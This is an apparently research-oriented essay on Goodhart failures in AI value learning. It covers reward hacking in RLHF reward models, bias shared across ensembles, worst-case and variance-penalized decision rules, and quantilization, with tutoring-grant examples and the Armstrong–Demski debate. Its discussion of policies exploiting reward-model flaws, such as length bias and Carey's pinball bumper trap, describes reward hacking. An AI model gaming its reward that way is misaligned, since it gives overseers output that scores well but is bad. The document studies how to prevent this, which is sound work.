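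Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) got better results with a more informative prior. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, they build each score from non-negative factors, under a prior that favours using only a few of them. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter base model, their reward model predicted 74.2 per cent of held-out human choices, compared with 68.8 per cent for a standard model and 69.9 per cent for an ensemble. When they used each model to pick the best of many answers, the standard model over-optimized according to a gold scorer, and theirs did not.

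Members of an ensemble tend to share a bias toward longer answers. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for the new model. Members can share an error because they share an unstated prior, and in that case changing the prior can reduce the error when adding members would not.

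Bayes' rule itself is harder to credit for the improvement. Duan and colleagues multiply the penalty for departing from the prior by 0.00001, the value that worked best, whereas Bayes' rule implies a multiplier of 1 for the factors of a single answer. Their result is therefore only loosely a posterior, and the preference for few factors may account for most of the gain. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) updates a posterior on a few demonstrations supplied during use. In principle, that would let people add evidence about unfamiliar answers after training.

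### Extremal or causal?

The shared flaws could be extremal or causal failures, and most of the experiments don't show which. For example, preferred summaries in the human data were slightly longer than rejected ones. Perhaps a little more length helps and too much harms, in which case the failure is extremal. Or perhaps better summaries merely tended to be longer, and adding words never helped, in which case it is causal. Both explanations predict that every member will reward length and the trained model will write too much.

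Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) test remedies for both causal and extremal failure in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, filters out irrelevant features, which addresses causal failure. They also find that answers that exploit the reward model lie far from ordinary answers in the model's internal representation, as one would expect from extremal failure, and they penalize that distance during training. Both remedies helped, but heavy training tends to exaggerate a false cue and move answers far from the data at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show which failure was responsible.

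The lists are a little more informative because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models could not have learned to favour them from a simple difference in frequency. This suggests bad extrapolation, although lists might still have been more common among preferred answers on certain kinds of question.

The sampling test from *Goodhart Taxonomy* could identify some causal failures. Researchers would look for answers the original model wrote before any training against the reward model that score as high as the trained model's answers. If people judge the original model's answers good and the trained model's bad, the failure is causal. The test can't be run when the trained model's answers score higher than anything the original model would write.

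## Would another rule than the average remove the remaining failures?

Value hypotheses can be combined in ways other than averaging. When Coste and colleagues picked answers by the lowest of five reward models' scores instead of the mean, the true score stopped falling as the search widened. Other researchers have subtracted a penalty where the models disagreed. A third proposal, quantilization, picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a set of actions that people already trust, instead of searching for the best action.

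### Penalizing disagreement

The minimum rule judges each action by its worst case. It picks the action a with the highest value of

min u_h(a), taken over every hypothesis h that still has some probability.

The size of the probabilities doesn't matter, so a hypothesis at 1 per cent counts as much as one at 90. The variance penalty keeps the average but subtracts something for disagreement. It maximizes

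M(a) − λ × Var(a),

where Var(a) is the variance of the action's utility across the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and λ is a number that sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose the tutoring foundation has four equally probable hypotheses and three plans, with utilities in months of lasting learning.

| Plan | Utility under each hypothesis | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.05 × variance |
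|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 12, 12, 12, −4 | 8 | −4 | 5.6 |
| Blend | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Seminar | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The foundation picks Drill if it goes by the average, Seminar if it goes by the minimum, and Blend if it uses the penalty.

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula. They rate an action by

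−b × log E[exp(−r/b)],

where r is the action's utility under a hypothesis, E averages over the posterior, and b is a positive number.

The formula is the solution to a small game. An imaginary opponent replaces the posterior probabilities pᵢ with other weights wᵢ to make the action look as bad as possible, but pays a fee of b times the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. The opponent therefore minimizes

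Σ wᵢrᵢ + b × Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/pᵢ).

Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights summing to one, gives wᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/b)/C, where C = E[exp(−r/b)]. Then log(wᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/b − log C. Substituting this into the sum cancels the utilities and leaves −b log C.

With b = 10, the opponent raises the weight of the hypothesis that counts against Drill from 25 to 62 per cent, and Drill's rating falls from 8 to 5.1. Blend gets 7.1 and Seminar stays at 6. With b = 1, Drill gets −2.6, Blend 4.4 and Seminar 6, so Seminar wins. As b grows without limit, the penalty for changing the weights becomes prohibitive and the formula approaches the average. As b shrinks to zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst hypothesis, and the formula approaches the minimum.

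If the utilities are normally distributed across the hypotheses, the formula equals M(a) − Var(a)/(2b) exactly, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b). If they aren't, the variance penalty can give a score that is far too low. For Drill with b = 1, the score is 8 − 24 = −16, although no hypothesis rates Drill below −4.

The right rule depends on how far the posterior can be trusted. Maximizing the average makes sense if the probabilities are reliable. Maximizing the minimum makes sense if they are worthless but the list of hypotheses still contains the truth, or something more pessimistic than the truth. The variance penalty makes sense if disagreement between the hypotheses is roughly normally distributed and b is well chosen. Hahami and colleagues take b from the penalty that developers already use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. They do this for simplicity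 and note that the two numbers need not agree. They also note that a variance estimated from five reward models is typically off by about 71 per cent.

The formula is cautious because it assumes an imaginary opponent; uncertainty alone doesn't imply caution. In the same paper, a Bayesian derivation without an opponent gives b × log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the rating of uncertain actions and puts Drill at 9.8. That derivation is no more neutral than the one with an opponent, because it relies on the convention that the chance of "success" is exponential in the reward.

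### What caution does to the four failures

A correct posterior mean has already removed the overestimate in regressional failure, so further caution makes forecasts too low and choices worse. Suppose a large pilot leaves one programme with a posterior mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, and a small pilot leaves another with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.67. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance gives ratings of 0.70 and 0.67, so the foundation funds the first and loses 0.2 on average. The minimum rule can't rank the two, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. The minimum can still improve on a plain ensemble mean, which isn't a posterior mean.

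Cautious rules help more against extremal failure. In the earlier tutoring example, the minimum rule gives 10 hours however improbable Burnout is, which forgoes 90 units if Steady is true. The penalty with λ = 0.05 reduces the choice from 100 hours to about 14 when Burnout has probability 0.1. But this protection depends on the probability. At 0.01, the foundation chooses about 71 hours, which are worth about −172 if Burnout is true.

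In the earlier example of causal failure, a foundation chooses between a sure gain of 1.0 and raising test scores, which gains 1.6 if scores cause learning and nothing otherwise. The minimum rule takes the sure gain even when the foundation is 90 per cent confident that scores cause learning. Although this rule seems the most careful about causes, under it the foundation never pays for an experiment to test them, however cheap, because in the worst case it ends up with the sure gain minus the cost of the experiment.

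When a provider may be inflating its reports, the minimum rule assumes the largest inflation on the foundation's list. If that is 3 and the foundation could instead renew a familiar programme worth 1, a newcomer needs many reports averaging more than about 4 to be chosen. Only about one honest programme in 30,000 is worth that much. A provider that inflates its reports by more than 3 can still win funding it doesn't deserve.

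Neither rule helps when all the hypotheses make the same error. Suppose all four hypotheses rate a fourth plan, Cram, at 12 months, because they all come from follow-up studies that ended before the pupils forgot what they had crammed. Then E[exp(−r/b)] is exp(−12/b), and the formula gives 12 for any b. Cram beats every other plan under the average, the minimum and the penalty. The list-writing assistants in the reward-model experiments are probably a real example.

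Neth explains why such agreement is a poor safeguard. Suppose no hypothesis includes a feature that matters, such as how much the pupils sleep. If resources are limited and the hypotheses always assign higher utility to more of the included features, the maximizing plan pushes the missing feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on it could go to an included one. Using several proxies instead of one doesn't help if nobody can measure the missing feature.

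### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI safety, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The rule needs a base distribution D, such as the probabilities with which a competent person would take each action. It orders the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to D:

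Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

With q = 1, the rule imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches taking the best action the person might ever take.

The guarantee follows from the fact that Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning the amount by which its score overstates its true value, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Then

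E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

A rule that samples from the top tenth has at most ten times the expected harm of following D, and one that samples from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times as much.

Suppose experienced grant officers are equally likely to pick any of 100 programmes. The programmes' scores are 1 to 100, and the officers' record shows that scores for their own picks are at most 0.55 too high on average. If the foundation funds the top scorer, all of the overstatement could be in that programme's score, which would then be 55 too high, so the guaranteed value is only 45. If the foundation draws at random from the top ten, the average score is 95.5 and the expected overstatement is at most 5.5, so the guaranteed expected value is 90. No other way of choosing guarantees more. If the average overstatement is at most 0.15, drawing from the top five gives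 the best guarantee, and if it is at most 0.01, funding the top scorer does.

This link between reliability and search appeals to Demski, who writes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that more certainty about the utility function should justify more optimization. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q this way, based on a bound on how well the learned proxy generalizes.

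The guarantee doesn't depend on why the score is wrong, so it covers extremal failure well. Suppose the grant officers would try 100 hours of tutoring once in 10,000 grants. A maximizer that assumes Steady is true always chooses 100 hours, and overstates the value by 360 if Burnout is true. A rule that samples from the top hundredth chooses 100 hours 1 per cent of the time, so its expected overstatement from that choice is 3.6. The rule never chooses more than 10 hours if the officers never would.

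The protection covers causal failure too, as long as the officers' average cost is the cost of the foundation taking those actions itself. Teachers who coach only the pupils who were about to improve may have an excellent record, but the foundation wouldn't get the same results by copying their coaching without knowing which pupils they had picked. Sampling from the top ten of a hundred also reduces the reward for cheating, since a provider that reaches the top gets only a one-in-ten chance of a grant. But a provider that can influence D, for instance by submitting the same programme under thirty names, can undo this protection.

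Quantilization is the wrong remedy for regressional failure. With 100 equally noisy pilots (noise variance 4), the top scorer has an average score of 5.6 and an average true value of 1.1. A random pick from the top ten has an average score of 3.9 and an average true value of 0.8. Picking at random shrinks the overestimate but doesn't remove it, and the chosen pilot is worse on average. A foundation that ranks pilots by posterior mean doesn't overestimate their value on average in either case.

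Ordinary noise also breaks the assumption that scores never understate the true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines this assumption. If scores can understate the true value by at most some amount, quantilization keeps a weaker guarantee. If only the overstatement is limited, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee, because an enormous gain can then offset an enormous loss in a good average record.

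Carey also tested the rule on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to forbid. The quantilizers learned from the better-scoring part of a set of human games. On all three tasks, they beat the agent that maximized the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on one, a hopping robot, and only when they learned from the top hundredth of the games. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the rule, and with five runs of each method, the comparison is rough.

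The guarantee also weakens when the agent acts many times, and MIRI lists repeated games among the rule's known problems. If a disaster takes five unusual steps, each with probability 1/100 under D, a person following D causes it once in ten billion attempts. An agent that samples each step from the top tenth might take each one with probability 1/10, and so cause it once in 100,000 attempts. Sampling whole plans instead of single steps would limit the increase to a factor of ten again, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

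Neth discusses a simpler way to limit optimization, stopping as soon as true value starts to fall. This avoids having to specify D, but it only works if one can tell when true value is falling. The foundation can't tell, because it waits years to learn what pupils remember.

### Can the average absorb the reasons for caution?

Armstrong defends the average in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), starting from the premise that nobody should adopt a rule such as the minimum without a reason to expect it to do better.

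The next premise is that any such reason is knowledge that designers can write into the value hypotheses. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example. An agent has a budget to divide among 1,005 quantities. People care about five of them for certain and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Some of the unknown quantities are 40 times as expensive to raise. If each hypothesis defines value as the average of the 105 quantities that matter, the agent leaves the expensive ones near zero. But people may find life intolerable if any one of the 105 is missing, and a designer who knows this can define value as the lowest of them. The agent still maximizes the average over hypotheses, but the new definition of value makes it spread its budget. Once there are about 40 expensive quantities, people almost certainly care about at least one, and the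 agent protects all 1,005.

The last premise is that the average gives each danger its proper weight, which is its size times its probability, whereas the minimum rule gives it unlimited weight. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 things is indispensable, each is equally likely to be the one, and one of them has already gone missing. A plan that ignores the loss is worth a million under 999 hypotheses and nothing under the hypothesis that the missing thing is the indispensable one, so its average is 999,000 and its minimum is zero. Another plan lowers the value to 1 under the 999 hypotheses for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the missing thing, which would make the value 1 under the last hypothesis too. Its minimum is a billionth, so the minimum rule ranks it higher. The ranking would be the same if the first plan were worth a trillion under the 999 hypotheses, so there is no limit to how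 much value following the rule can sacrifice.

This is a strong case against the minimum rule, but Armstrong says the general claim is not fully proven, and accepts that the average can sacrifice a quantity that matters if the hypotheses omit it or fail to mark it as indispensable. Errors in the numbers, such as how many of the 1,000 things matter, do much less harm.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski doubts the second premise, partly because a mixture of imperfect utility functions is itself imperfect, and partly because the world is too complicated for an agent to write down an adequate distribution. The designers may then know that their hypotheses go wrong somewhere without knowing where.

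From the officers' record, the foundation knows that the hundred programmes' scores are at most 0.55 too high on average, but not which scores are too high. To use this in an average, it has to say where the error probably lies. If it spreads the error evenly, every programme loses 0.55 and the top scorer still wins. If it believes that each score above 90 is really worth 90, which fits the record exactly, the top ten are all equally good. Some set of beliefs therefore justifies the quantilizer's choice, as Armstrong would expect. But the foundation has no evidence for that set over the other, and would be adopting it because it already wanted a guarantee.

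Quantilization also requires knowledge, since someone has to supply D and the bound on its average cost. I think the dispute depends on whether a designer can more easily get right the value of extreme actions or a record of ordinary ones. The record is probably easier for a foundation that has made grants for many years, but there may be no useful record for an agent that has to do something no person has done.

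Demski also mentions a compromise, which is to raise each hypothesis's utility to the power of that hypothesis's weight and multiply the results. In the earlier choice between paperclips, staples and 40 objects that serve as both, this product is zero for making only paperclips or only staples, and 40 for making the objects that serve as both. An agent maximizing the product never reduces one hypothesis's utility to zero for the sake of the others. But the product needs utilities with a meaningful zero, and Demski expects it to have problems of its own.

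### Does an opponent call for random choice?

Whether adversarial failure calls for randomization, as Demski suggested, depends on what the opponent can react to.

A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of a driver who must cross ground where an enemy has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. Take a version with two roads and one mine. If the driver passes over the mine, it explodes 80 per cent of the time on the gravel road and 40 per cent on the mud road.

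Suppose first that the driver has fixed beliefs and thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road. The risk is 40 per cent on gravel and 20 per cent on mud, so the driver should take the mud road. Choosing by coin toss would give a risk of 30 per cent. The expected utility of a lottery over actions is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and a Bayesian with fixed beliefs therefore gains nothing by randomizing.

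Now suppose the enemy can predict the driver's decision but not the roll of a die. If the driver always takes the mud road, the enemy mines it and the risk is 40 per cent. If the driver rolls a die and takes gravel one time in three and mud otherwise, the risk is 27 per cent whichever road is mined (1/3 × 0.8 on gravel, or 2/3 × 0.4 on mud). Randomizing helps here because the enemy can't predict which road the driver will take.

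The commenter asked whether this amounts to the minimum rule, since the driver plans for the worst place the enemy could put the mine. It does if the driver applies the rule to lotteries. A driver who applies it to single roads takes the mud road and accepts the 40 per cent.

Averaging can also recommend the lottery if the driver uses it to compare ways of deciding instead of roads, and includes the hypothesis that the enemy predicts the decision. Demski grants that such reasoning is more or less within the scope of Bayesianism. But the average also counts the risk that the lottery adds when the enemy can't predict the decision. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has an informant who knows the driver's decision, and that an enemy without one always mines the gravel road. Always taking the mud road then has a risk of 4 per cent, while the lottery still has a risk of 27 per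 cent.

Demski adds that the opponent in such arguments need not be real. A guarantee that holds wherever the error lies is mathematically the same as a guarantee against an opponent who sees the rule and then places the error. That is why the quantilizer's guarantee favours a random draw from the top ten programmes. But if the errors were there before the foundation chose its rule, their location doesn't depend on that choice. A foundation with a sound posterior then loses nothing by taking the programme with the highest average, and the random draw only protects it against ignorance of where the errors are.
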